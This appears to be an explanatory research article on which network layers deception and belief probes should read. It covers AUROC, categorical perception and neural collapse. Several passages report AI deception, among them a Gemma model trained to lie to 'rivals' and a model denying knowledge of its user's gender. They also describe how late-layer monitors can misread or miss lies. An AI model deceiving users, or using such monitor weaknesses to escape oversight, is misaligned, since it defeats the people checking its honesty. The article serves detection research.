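# Where in the Depth of a Network Monitors Should Read Beliefs and Intentions

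## Layers, probes and what a monitor can read

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal numbers and raises an alarm when they resemble those from known cases of lying or misuse in its training data. Such monitors need little extra computation, because the model computes the numbers anyway, and in principle they can catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Google already uses them on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The numbers change at every step of the model's computation, so whoever builds a monitor has to choose which step it reads.

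*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to show how much the choice of layer can matter. The system prompt (the text a model receives before the user writes anything) states that an access flag has the value 1. A user then says "I am your rival" and asks for the flag's value. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 42 layers, rewarding it for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. After training, it gave rivals the wrong value every time. A monitor could catch the lie by reading the flag's value from the model's activations and comparing it with the reply. This works at earlier layers. At the last layer, a monitor trained only on conversations with allies ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, so its reading agreed with the lie.

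### Layers and positions

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers in sequence. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the probability is high for *Louisiana* and low for *banana*. Within each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "in" can take in information from the vectors at "New" and "Orleans". Then a small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately.

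Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at a given position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write one layer's update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the total halfway through the layer, once attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

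Every layer only adds to what earlier layers wrote, but an addition can cancel earlier content, so information can be lost with depth. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) deleted and swapped whole layers, and hypothesizes from the results that the last layers do some of this cancelling, removing features the model no longer needs. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) claims instead that the additive structure preserves information across depth.

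The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore leaves 32,000 vectors that a monitor might read, each identified by its layer and token position. Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often give a layer's relative depth, which is its number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32, for example, has depth 0.5. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) read six layers at depths from 0.3 to 0.9. Layers at the same relative depth do not necessarily have the same function in different models. In Jayabahu's game, the reading began to go wrong at different layers in different model families.

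Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. In the flag game the token "1" comes before the word "rival", so no reading at that token, at any depth, can show whether the model is about to lie. The last position can draw on the whole input, which is why *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) and much earlier work read there. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model need not still represent its verdict on "Boston is in the US" at the full stop. Earlier work that *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on found that the signal for factual errors is strongest at the tokens that spell out the answer, such as *Columbia* for the capital of South Carolina. So comparing layers at one position does not show which layer is best at another.

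### Linear probes and how to score them

The usual monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot h_\ell(x) + b$$

For a stream of 4,096 numbers the probe has 4,096 weights, which make up $w$, and one constant $b$. A high score means "deceptive", say, and the alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. To find the weights, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs the model on them without changing it, saves the vectors at the chosen layer and position, and searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the logistic loss,

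$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s(x_i)}\right)$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. A deceptive example with a score of 5 adds about 0.007 to the sum. With a score of −5 it adds about 5, so confident mistakes dominate the fit. Researchers who compare layers usually repeat the whole fit at each one, because a direction that separates lies from honest replies at layer 20 need not do so at layer 40.

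What a probe learns depends on its labels. For the standard deception probe, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, contrasting instructions to be honest or to deceive (*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a later version of this method, which inserts the same reply after both instructions, as if the model had written it, and discards the reply's last five tokens so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the finished sentence is true. The label records only which instruction the model received, so it doesn't show whether the model lied.

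Most comparisons of layers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a probe scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest replies at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply (all but 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

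An AUROC of 0.14 means that honest replies outscore lies in 86 of every 100 pairs, so the same probe with its sign flipped would have an AUROC of 0.86. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in Llama-3.3-70B. With the same probe recipe and the same lies, AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Flipping the sign is not much help for a deployed monitor, because somebody must first notice the reversal, and that takes labelled lies of the kind the monitor is meant to find. AUROC also doesn't depend on where the alarm threshold is set. The layer-40 probe ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

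### What counts as a belief or an intention

Most of this literature defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector needs some account of what a model believes. Under the workable definition, which is behavioural, a model believes what it treats as true, and its answers show this when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Al Zami and colleagues define belief in nearly the same way, and *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes a similar definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Herrmann and Levinstein set a stricter standard, by which an internal representation is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used when the model chooses its output. This is probably a better account of belief, but it is much harder to use for labelling data.

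An intention is an aim that the model's later behaviour carries out. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise test, in which an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, were it also certain to bring about that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

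By this test, the model in the flag game intends to say something false but probably doesn't intend to deceive anybody. It earned reward for giving a rival the wrong value, regardless of what the rival then believed. Presumably it would still give the wrong value if the rival were certain to be misled anyway.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, regard this sort of doubt about whether a false answer is a deliberate lie as the main bottleneck in the field. A false answer can be a trained reflex, like an opossum playing dead, or it can be role-play. One popular test casts the model as a trading bot that receives an inside tip, may trade on it, and then has to tell its boss whether it had one. The model may treat the whole scenario as fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that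 it was Qwen, a different company's model, and had so much trouble convincing it otherwise that they think the prompt changed its belief about itself.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows that it is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to believe that its user is a woman. The model used feminine French endings when it translated the user's sentences and wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user's gender, but told the user that it had no information about it. Few test models give such clear evidence. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs in question. They also note that verifying a hidden belief requires detecting it somehow, so every verified lie is one that some method can already catch. This complicates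 comparisons between layers, because a probe that fails at every depth may be failing on cases that contain no lie.

### Present, readable, used

Even with perfect labels, a probe may score poorly at a layer either because the information is absent there or because it is present in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

The flag game shows how a layer can contain information that a linear probe can't read. Suppose the residual stream at some late layer held only two facts: the value $a$ that the model is about to give, and whether the user is a rival ($r = 1$) or an ally ($r = 0$). Together they determine the flag, which equals $a$ for an ally and the opposite of $a$ for a rival. A linear probe would compute a score $ua + vr + b$, which must be positive when the flag is 1 and negative when it is 0. The flag is 1 at $a=1, r=0$ and at $a=0, r=1$, and adding those two requirements gives $u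 + v + 2b > 0$. The flag is 0 at $a=0, r=0$ and at $a=1, r=1$, and adding those gives $u + v + 2b < 0$. No weights satisfy both inequalities. In Jayabahu's experiment, a linear probe did recover the flag at the last layer once its training data included rivals, so the real model must have kept more than these two facts.

A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of its own, could solve the puzzle, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats the decoder's complexity as something to measure. But a strong enough probe can work out an answer that the model never did, or fit noise. The usual check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how well it does. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting that baseline, and they prefer simple probes for the same reason.

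Whether the model *uses* what the probe reads is a further question, and no probe score answers it. Activations can contain leftovers that later layers ignore. The flag may be one of them: the prompt states it outright, so a probe that recovers it could be reading a copy of the input. To find out, one has to intervene. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the probe's direction from the residual stream,

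$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

and watches whether the model's behaviour changes. A change suggests that the model relied on something along that direction. No change proves little, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. The original experiments with this method found that probe accuracy need not track how much a task depends on the information, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts.

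The layers where a probe reads information best can differ from the layers where the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, altering the object tokens in middle layers changed the answer, although probes read the count there only weakly. In the final layers, probes read the count well from those tokens, but altering them had no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter can tolerate this mismatch, because it only needs to detect information that is present. They are surely right about familiar cases. In unfamiliar cases, however, information that the network doesn't use may stop accompanying the behaviour the filter is meant to detect.

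### Two predictions about late layers

Categorical perception is the tendency to tell apart two items from different categories more easily than two equally different items from the same category. In a network, distances between representations would stretch at the category boundary and shrink inside each category.

If language models stretch the differences between categories and compress the differences within them, and do so more strongly with depth, a probe on late layers should easily separate honest replies from deceptive ones but struggle to tell an evasion from an outright lie, or 95% confidence from 70%. There is some evidence of this stretching in language models. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found it where numbers gain a digit, as from 9 to 10.

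A rival prediction is that late layers could drop the verdict, because the residual stream at the last layer and last position only has to yield a probability for each possible next token. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* describes late layers as turning meaning into specific next-token predictions, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) finds that models first build up a full representation of the text and then narrow it toward the next token. A reply that begins "I don't know" begins with the same word whether it is honest or not, so late layers could lose the difference along with everything else that isn't needed to predict that word.

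The evidence for a general decline toward the output does not distinguish between the two accounts. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that intermediate layers often beat the last one across 32 text-embedding tasks, but under either account the last layer would do worse on tasks that need fine detail. Narrowing also need not erase information. Probe results in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) suggest that when a model is instructed to lie, late layers change which token it outputs while the model still represents the facts.

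Under both accounts, fine detail fades in the late layers, but they differ on whether the coarse label fades too. A fair test therefore has to track a coarse label and a fine one through the same layers at the same token position. Categorical perception is the better explanation if the coarse label stays readable to the end while the fine one fades. If both peak in the middle layers and fall together, the results favour a shift toward predicting the next word.

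## Experiments on category boundaries in people and image classifiers

The idea that learning categories distorts perception comes from research on speech. In 1957 Alvin Liberman and colleagues synthesised a series of syllables that ran from /ba/ to /da/. These syllables differ in the second formant, a band of sound energy whose pitch depends on where the tongue is. The band glides up into the vowel after a /b/ and down into it after a /d/, and the team changed the glide by the same amount at each step.

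Listeners did two tasks. In the identification task, they heard one syllable at a time and named its consonant. Their answers switched abruptly from "b" to "d", within a step or two. The series continued to /ga/, with another abrupt switch on the way, as *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* describes. In the discrimination task, known as ABX, they heard two different syllables, A and B, then a third, X, and said which of the first two it matched. As Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal recount in *Categorical Perception* (2021), American listeners were better at telling a /ba/ from a /da/ than at telling apart two /ba/s that differed physically by the same amount. Along the series, discrimination peaks at the category boundary.

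The original theory took this to mean that listeners discard the sound and keep only the label. That gives a precise prediction. Suppose a listener labels A as "b" on a fraction $p_A$ of trials and B as "b" on a fraction $p_B$. If A and B get the same label, the listener has to guess. If they get different labels, the listener picks the one that matches the label of X. Averaged over all cases, the chance of a correct answer is

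$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(p_A - p_B)^2}{2}$$

For two syllables that the listener calls "b" 95% and 85% of the time, the formula predicts 50.5% correct discrimination, barely above chance. For a pair at 90% and 10%, it predicts 82%. Real listeners have always done better than the formula predicts, even in Liberman's own experiments, so they must keep some information besides the label. Most researchers who still use the term "categorical perception" therefore mean only that discrimination is better across a boundary than within a category. Experimenters have reported this weaker effect for musical intervals, colours between blue and green, and faces morphed from Kennedy to Clinton, and also in songbirds.

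### Detail that the tasks hid

The weaker claim is also disputed. McMurray (2022, *The myth of categorical perception*) argues that the effect is an artefact of the tasks, and that fifty years of further work have produced little strong evidence for any form of it. On this view, listeners encode sounds roughly continuously and keep the fine detail because it helps them later.

ABX tests memory as well as hearing. When X arrives, the listener has to remember A and B, and the memory of a sound fades faster than the memory of its label. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu, McMurray and colleagues, 2022) collects the evidence for this. In 2003 Schouten and colleagues ran several discrimination tasks on the same sounds. The less a task relied on memory, the better listeners did within categories, and in the least demanding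 task their performance was strong and unrelated to the boundary. Longer pauses between the sounds made performance more categorical. Colours allow an even simpler test because an experimenter can show them side by side. When Roberson and colleagues did this in 2009, the peak at the boundary disappeared.

*Grouping in object recognition* describes a similar result for voice onset time, the delay between the burst of a consonant and the vibration of the vocal cords. The delay is about 0 milliseconds for /b/ and 40 for /p/, and the boundary is around 20. When listeners hear a single sound and only have to say whether it was A or B, they can detect far smaller differences than in ABX, and the size of those differences is unrelated to the boundaries in their language.

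Reaction times also show that listeners register differences they do not report. In 1974, Pisoni and Tash asked people whether two sounds were the same. People took longer to answer when the sounds were slightly different but from one category than when they were identical. Eye movements give more direct evidence. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment in which people heard a word between *beach* and *peach* and clicked on the matching picture. They looked at the peach more when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was 0, even on trials where they clicked the beach. *Maintaining information about speech input during accent adaptation* recounts another experiment, which used pairs such as *telephone* and *Delaware*. When listeners had started to look at the wrong picture, they took longer to recover if the first consonant was more ambiguous, even though the rest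 of the word had made clear which word it was. So they still had access to detail about the consonant after hearing later sounds.

Identification tasks have a different problem, because listeners have to answer "b" or "p" even if they heard something in between. Suppose a sound seems 60% /b/-like to two listeners. One always picks the likelier option, so she answers "b" every time and her curve has a sharp step. The other answers in proportion, saying "b" on 60% of trials, and her curve has a gentle slope. Apfelbaum and colleagues recommend that listeners instead mark a point on a line between the two consonants. These ratings also distinguish a listener who marks the 60% point every time from one who jumps between the ends of the line but has the same average. The second listener is inconsistent rather than sensitive to detail. Young children seem to be like this, because their forced-choice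 curves are shallower than those of older children, yet their eye movements respond less to differences within a category.

Recordings of brain activity suggest that the brain can hold a speech sound's label and its acoustic detail at the same time. In *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, Beach, Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues (2021) used 306 sensors to measure the magnetic fields of 24 people's brains while playing them ten syllables between /ba/ and /da/. For each millisecond, they trained a linear classifier, much like a probe, to predict from the sensors whether the person would report "ba" or "da". The classifier did better than chance in three periods, the first beginning 165 milliseconds after the sound started and the last ending at 680 milliseconds.

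To see what else the signals contained, Beach and colleagues trained classifiers to separate each of the 45 pairs of syllables and compared the results with two models. In the perceptual model, a pair is easy to separate if people label the two syllables differently. In the ambiguity model, a pair is easy to separate if one syllable is clear and the other is ambiguous, so the two ends of the series count as similar. The perceptual model fitted better in the first period and the ambiguity model in the last, when a classifier could still decode the label from the signals. The same shift occurred when people ignored the sounds and watched for photographs.

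A confidence probe would need this sort of graded information, but the information may not be about the sound itself. Beach and colleagues think that much of it could reflect the difficulty of the decision, or people's doubts about their answers. They also tested only one series of syllables. Apfelbaum and colleagues cite other evidence that is more clearly about the sound. Electrical recordings of the brain track voice onset time continuously at about 100 milliseconds, and one experiment could still detect it at up to 900 milliseconds.

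### What remains of the effect

Most defenders of categorical perception no longer claim that people hear only labels. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal argue that learning a category changes the stages that encode a sound, before any stage that chooses a label. On this view, discrimination should peak at the boundary between categories but remain possible within them, which is roughly what experiments find. They cite recordings from electrodes in the temporal lobe in which two syllables from the same category produced more similar activity than two from different categories. In another experiment, the brainstem tracked changes in a vowel continuously, while later activity in the cortex grouped the vowels by category. Bidelman and Carter (2023), in *Continuous dynamics in behavior reveal interactions between perceptual warping in categorization*, also treat this warping of perception as real, but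 in their account it makes listeners more decisive, not necessarily more accurate.

The two camps are closer than the word "myth" suggests. Apfelbaum and colleagues cite evidence that some people categorise more gradually than others largely because their perception of the sound is less warped near the boundary, which presupposes some warping. *Phonetic Variability Leads to Gradient Speech Perception* (2026) starts from the position that speech sounds are based on categories but that listeners remain sensitive to variation within them. The strong theory is surely false, but the weaker effect, which ABX experiments exaggerated, probably exists in some later stages of processing.

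The same mistake is easy to make with probes. A researcher might train a probe to separate confident answers from unsure ones, set a threshold, and find that answers at 95% and 70% confidence are classified the same way. The layer may still represent the difference, because the probe wasn't trained to detect it. To check, the researcher would need to train another probe on the finer label and test it on new examples. Averages can mislead in the opposite direction. A mean score of 0.6 over a hundred prompts could come from a hundred scores near 0.6, or from sixty near 1 and forty near 0. Only the first would be evidence of a graded representation, so it helps to look at the individual scores.

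### Digits, cats and dogs

Artificial networks avoid some of these problems, since a researcher can read every unit in every layer without asking for a response. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used this access to repeat the speech experiment on image classifiers. They began with 4s and 9s, which classifiers often confuse, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

The experiment needs images that change gradually from a 4 into a 9. Mixing the pixels of two images only superimposes them, so Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. Codes between those of a 4 and a 9 yield plausible digits in between. They made 16 such images, showed them to a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, and measured how far each layer's activations moved from one image to the next. The measure was the cosine distance,

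$$D(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \frac{f(x_1)\cdot f(x_2)}{\|f(x_1)\|\,\|f(x_2)\|}$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of activations that image $x$ produces in the layer. The distance is 0 if two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Before training, it was about the same at every step. After training, it had a clear peak at the point where the classifier's answer changed from 4 to 9.

In a larger experiment, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compared the three hidden layers of a classifier, using series of 50 images between many pairs of digits. They lined up the series at the point where the classifier's answer changed and found a peak in all three layers, which was more pronounced in deeper layers. They had made 4,500 series and kept 1,650, discarding those that passed too close to a third digit or had a boundary too near one end. This selection was sensible for studying boundaries, but it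 means that the result describes clean divisions between two categories. It is much less obvious that an evasive answer lies on a clean path from honesty to lying.

In the experiment with cats and dogs, the network had three blocks of convolutional layers, in which each unit responds to a small patch of the image, followed by a layer that averages over the whole image. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained it on 25,000 photographs until its accuracy was about 95%. Then they showed it a loop of 28 generated images that turned a dog into a cat, that cat into a different cat, the second cat into a second dog, and the second dog back into the first. The loop included changes within a species as well as between species.

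In the early layers, the biggest jump between neighbouring images came when a tongue appeared, which was also the biggest change in the pixels. In the last hidden layer, the tongue made no visible difference, and only the images on either side of the cat-dog boundary were far apart. In the last convolutional layers, the distance peaked clearly at the boundary, but there was also some distance between images of the same species. A monitor that had to detect tongues would presumably do better with an early layer. However, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did not train a probe to look for the tongue, so a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations might still have revealed it.

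### The categoricality index

Morphs test particular boundaries. To describe a whole layer, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also computed a categoricality index. They drew 1,000 pairs of images from the same category and 1,000 pairs from different categories, all of them images that the network had not trained on, and measured the cosine distance for each pair. Let $F_{\text{same}}(d)$ be the fraction of same-category pairs whose distance is at most $d$, and $F_{\text{diff}}(d)$ the same fraction for pairs from different categories. The index is the largest gap between the two,

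$$K = \max_d \left| F_{\text{same}}(d) - F_{\text{diff}}(d) \right|$$

which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Suppose 80% of same-category pairs are within a distance of 0.3, compared with 25% of the other pairs. The gap at 0.3 is then 0.55, and if no other distance gives a larger gap, the index is 0.55. An index of 0 means that the two sets of distances have the same distribution. An index of 1 means that some cut-off separates them perfectly.

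An older index, from Mehrer and colleagues, uses only the average distances. If the average distance is 0.6 between items in different categories and 0.2 between items in the same category, the index equals (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.5, regardless of how much the two sets of distances overlap. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal prefer their own index because it is higher when the overlap is small.

They applied the index to VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights and 1,000 categories. In a copy with random weights, the index was about the same in every layer. In the trained network, the first layers scored about the same as in the random copy, the middle layers somewhat higher, and the last convolutional layers much higher. The last two hidden layers, which are dense (each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before), scored highest.

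Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal point out that part of this rise is unavoidable, because pixels are not arranged by category and the output has to be. The gradual increase, which begins well before the output, is more informative. They had used more dropout (randomly switching units off during training to add noise) in deeper layers, so they also checked whether dropout caused the rise. When they trained without it on the digits, the index still rose with depth, though slightly less steeply.

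A layer with a high index may still retain detail. The index depends only on the order of the distances, so it equals 1 whenever every same-category pair is closer than every different-category pair. For example, it would equal 1 in a layer where same-category distances range from 0.1 to 0.2 and the others from 0.5 to 0.6, and detail would be easy to find there. It would still equal 1 if the same-category distances were a hundred times smaller, though the detail would then be faint. The index measures how far the category dominates the geometry. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest using it to decide where to cut a network that is being reused for a new task, keeping the general-purpose early layers and retraining the specialised later ones. By the same reasoning, a probe for something that the network never learned to classify should probably read a layer before the specialised ones.

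### Detail unrelated to the category

Several studies of vision seem to point the other way. In *Explicit Information for Category-Orthogonal Object Properties Increases Along the Ventral Stream*, Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys looking at objects against natural backgrounds. They trained simple decoders to recover properties unrelated to what an object is, such as its position, size and pose. Decoding improved at later stages of visual processing, whereas it should have worsened if the visual system discarded these properties in order to recognise objects. The decoders recovered even position better from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage, than from earlier areas, and an artificial network showed the same pattern across its layers.

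Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021) found something similar in *Category-Orthogonal Object Features Guide Information Processing in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained for Object Categorization*. They trained a recurrent network, which processes an image over several time steps and can send information from later layers back to earlier ones, to name objects in cluttered scenes. Linear readouts could recover an object's location, scale and orientation from every layer, and did so better at later time steps. Disturbing this information made the network worse at naming the object, so the network was using it.

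*Prune and Distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) reports that training makes single units in VGG16 lose information about simple image features, while the network becomes better at recognising an object across different views. Earlier recordings from rat visual cortex had shown a similar change.

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Muratore and colleagues looked at single units, whereas Hong and colleagues decoded from whole populations, and a population can carry information that is hard to detect in any single unit. Suppose two units have activations $u_1 = c + x$ and $u_2 = c - x$, where $c$ depends on the category and varies a lot, and $x$ is the object's position and varies a little. Position is hard to read from either unit alone, because most of the variation in its activation comes from $c$. But half the difference, $(u_1 - u_2)/2$, is exactly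 $x$, and a linear probe can find that combination. Category information can be just as hard to detect in single cells. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe recordings in which the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys looked only weakly categorical cell by cell, but more categorical when researchers analysed the whole population.

Distances and decoders also measure different things. In this example, two images that differ only in position are close together, so a plot of distances would suggest that information about position had been lost, even though a decoder would recover it perfectly. When decoding improves with depth, the later layers need not contain more information about position. The pixels already contain it, and the network may only be turning it into a form that a linear decoder can use.

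The effect of a category boundary also depends on the kind of detail. In a small simulation with two overlapping categories on a plane, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that the trained network was most precise in the direction across the boundary and much less precise in the direction along it. Their theory derives this effect from the penalty for confusing categories. It predicts stretching and compression along a path that crosses a boundary, and little change along a path parallel to it. An object's position is like the parallel path, since moving a dog across the picture does not make it more like a cat. Degrees of confidence are more like the path from 4 to 9, which crosses a boundary. If a model had learned to separate "sure" from "unsure", compression should mainly affect differences far from the boundary, such as 95% against 99%, and differences close to it should become easier to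 read.

What a network keeps depends on its task and structure. Knowing where an object is helps to identify it in a cluttered scene, but not when the object is a handwritten digit in the middle of a blank square. The network for cats and dogs also averages over all positions before its decision, which removes most of the information about location, whatever the training objective. Language models have no such averaging step, and they must predict every kind of word that people write, so training favors keeping far more than one set of categories.

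### Neural collapse

The most extreme compression occurs in classifiers that keep training after they have stopped making mistakes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, studied image classifiers past the point where they label every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for all training images of one category converged toward a single point, the category's mean. The means themselves spread out as evenly as possible. After subtracting the overall average, any two of $C$ category means have a cosine similarity of

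$$\cos(\mu_i, \mu_j) = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

which is −0.11 for ten categories. In a fully collapsed layer, no probe of any kind could tell one training image of a dog from another, because their vectors would be identical.

This outcome depends on fairly special conditions: each image has one correct label, the categories are about equally common, and training continues long after the errors are gone. The layer also needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, or the means cannot spread out evenly. Even then, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that the collapse often occurs on the training images but not on new ones. The paper also gives examples in which more collapse made the last layer less useful for a new task. A probe is in this situation when it is used to detect something the network was not trained to classify.

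Pretraining a language model to predict the next token violates nearly all of these conditions. The same words can have many continuations, so the training error never reaches zero. Some tokens are much more common than others. Llama-3.3-70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens but a residual stream of only 8,192 dimensions, far too few for an even arrangement. Even if its last layer did collapse, the categories would be next tokens rather than honest and deceptive replies.

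## What theory says depth can lose and what it only makes harder to read

The stretching at category boundaries in image classifiers follows from their training objective. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal first derive it for the simple case where a single number $x$ describes the input. For the digits, $x$ could be an image's position on the path from a 4 to a 9. A layer responds to $x$ with activations $r$, which include some random noise, as in a brain or a network trained with dropout. The rest of the network turns $r$ into a probability for each category.

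### Why categorizing stretches the boundary

Noise in the layer's response limits how well anyone can use it to tell two inputs apart. If a unit has average activation $f(x)$ and noise with standard deviation $s$, its averages for two nearby inputs, $x$ and $x+\delta x$, differ by about $f'(x)\,\delta x$. Dividing the size of that difference by $s$ gives $d'$ ("d-prime"), the usual measure of discrimination in psychology. When $d'$ is 0, the responses are indistinguishable. When it is 2, an observer who sees one response to each input can tell which response came from which input 92% of the time.

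Fisher information measures the same sensitivity per unit of $x$. For the layer's code, it is

$$F_{\text{code}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln P(r \mid x)}{\partial x}\right)^2\right]$$

which for the single unit with Gaussian noise equals $f'(x)^2/s^2$. If the noise in different units is independent, their contributions add up. For a small step,

$$d' = |\delta x|\sqrt{F_{\text{code}}(x)}$$

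The categories have a Fisher information too. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an input at $x$ belongs to category $y$, and $P'(y \mid x)$ is its slope, then

$$F_{\text{cat}}(x) = \sum_y \frac{P'(y \mid x)^2}{P(y \mid x)}$$

This is large where a small change in $x$ makes a big difference to the category, which usually means near a boundary.

Because of the noise, a decoder that sees $r$ can estimate $x$ only with some error $\varepsilon$. The variance of an unbiased estimate is at least $1/F_{\text{code}}(x)$, a limit known as the Cramér–Rao bound, and a good decoder gets close to it. An error of $\varepsilon$ makes the category probabilities slightly wrong, which raises the expected log loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 F_{\text{cat}}(x)$. Averaging over the errors replaces $\varepsilon^2$ with $1/F_{\text{code}}(x)$. Averaging over the inputs, weighted by how common each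 one is, gives the coding cost:

$$C_{\text{coding}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[F_{\text{cat}}(x) \,/\, F_{\text{code}}(x)\big]$$

Very high sensitivity everywhere would bring this loss close to zero, but a layer has a limited range of activations and a limited number of units, so more sensitivity in one place means less elsewhere. Because sensitivity reduces the loss most where $F_{\text{cat}}$ is large, near the boundary between categories, the best code stretches the region around that boundary and compresses the rest.

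How much it stretches depends on the limit. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that if the limit is on how much information the layer carries about its input, the optimum is $F_{\text{code}} = F_{\text{cat}}$. Under other limits, the optimal $F_{\text{code}}$ is a different increasing function of $F_{\text{cat}}$.

### A worked example

Suppose two equally common categories have bell-shaped distributions along $x$, centred at −0.5 and +0.5, each with variance 0.25. The log odds that an input belongs to the right-hand category are

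$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{(x+0.5)^2-(x-0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.25} = 4x$$

so $P = \sigma(4x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of $P$ is $4P(1-P)$, and the formula for $F_{\text{cat}}$ reduces to $16P(1-P)$. At the boundary, $x = 0$ and $P = 0.5$, so $F_{\text{cat}}$ is 4. At $x = 1$, where $P$ is 0.98, it is only about 0.28.

In a code that matches $F_{\text{cat}}$, discriminability scales with the square root of $F_{\text{cat}}$, so a small step at the boundary is $\sqrt{4/0.28}$, or about 3.8, times as easy to detect as the same step at $x = 1$. If the limit were instead on the total number of distinguishable steps along the line, the factor would be about 3. Either way the compression is moderate, so an input well inside a category is harder to locate, but the code still represents its position.

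The compression applies to equal steps in $x$, which here are equal steps in evidence, not in probability. Going from 95% to 99% takes a step of 0.41 in $x$, and adding up the small steps in the matched code gives a $d'$ of 0.25 for that move. A step of the same length centred on the boundary, from about 30% to 70%, has a $d'$ of 0.80. But a move of four percentage points at the boundary, from 50% to 54%, has a $d'$ of only 0.08. So even an optimal code for categories has no particular tendency to merge 95% with 99% when steps are measured in percentage points.

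### What carries over to deep networks

The 2025 paper extends the argument to networks that have to find the relevant features themselves. It starts from the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers and language models, and splits its average into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(Y \mid S) + \big[I(Y;S) - I(Y;R)\big] + C_{\text{decoding}}$$

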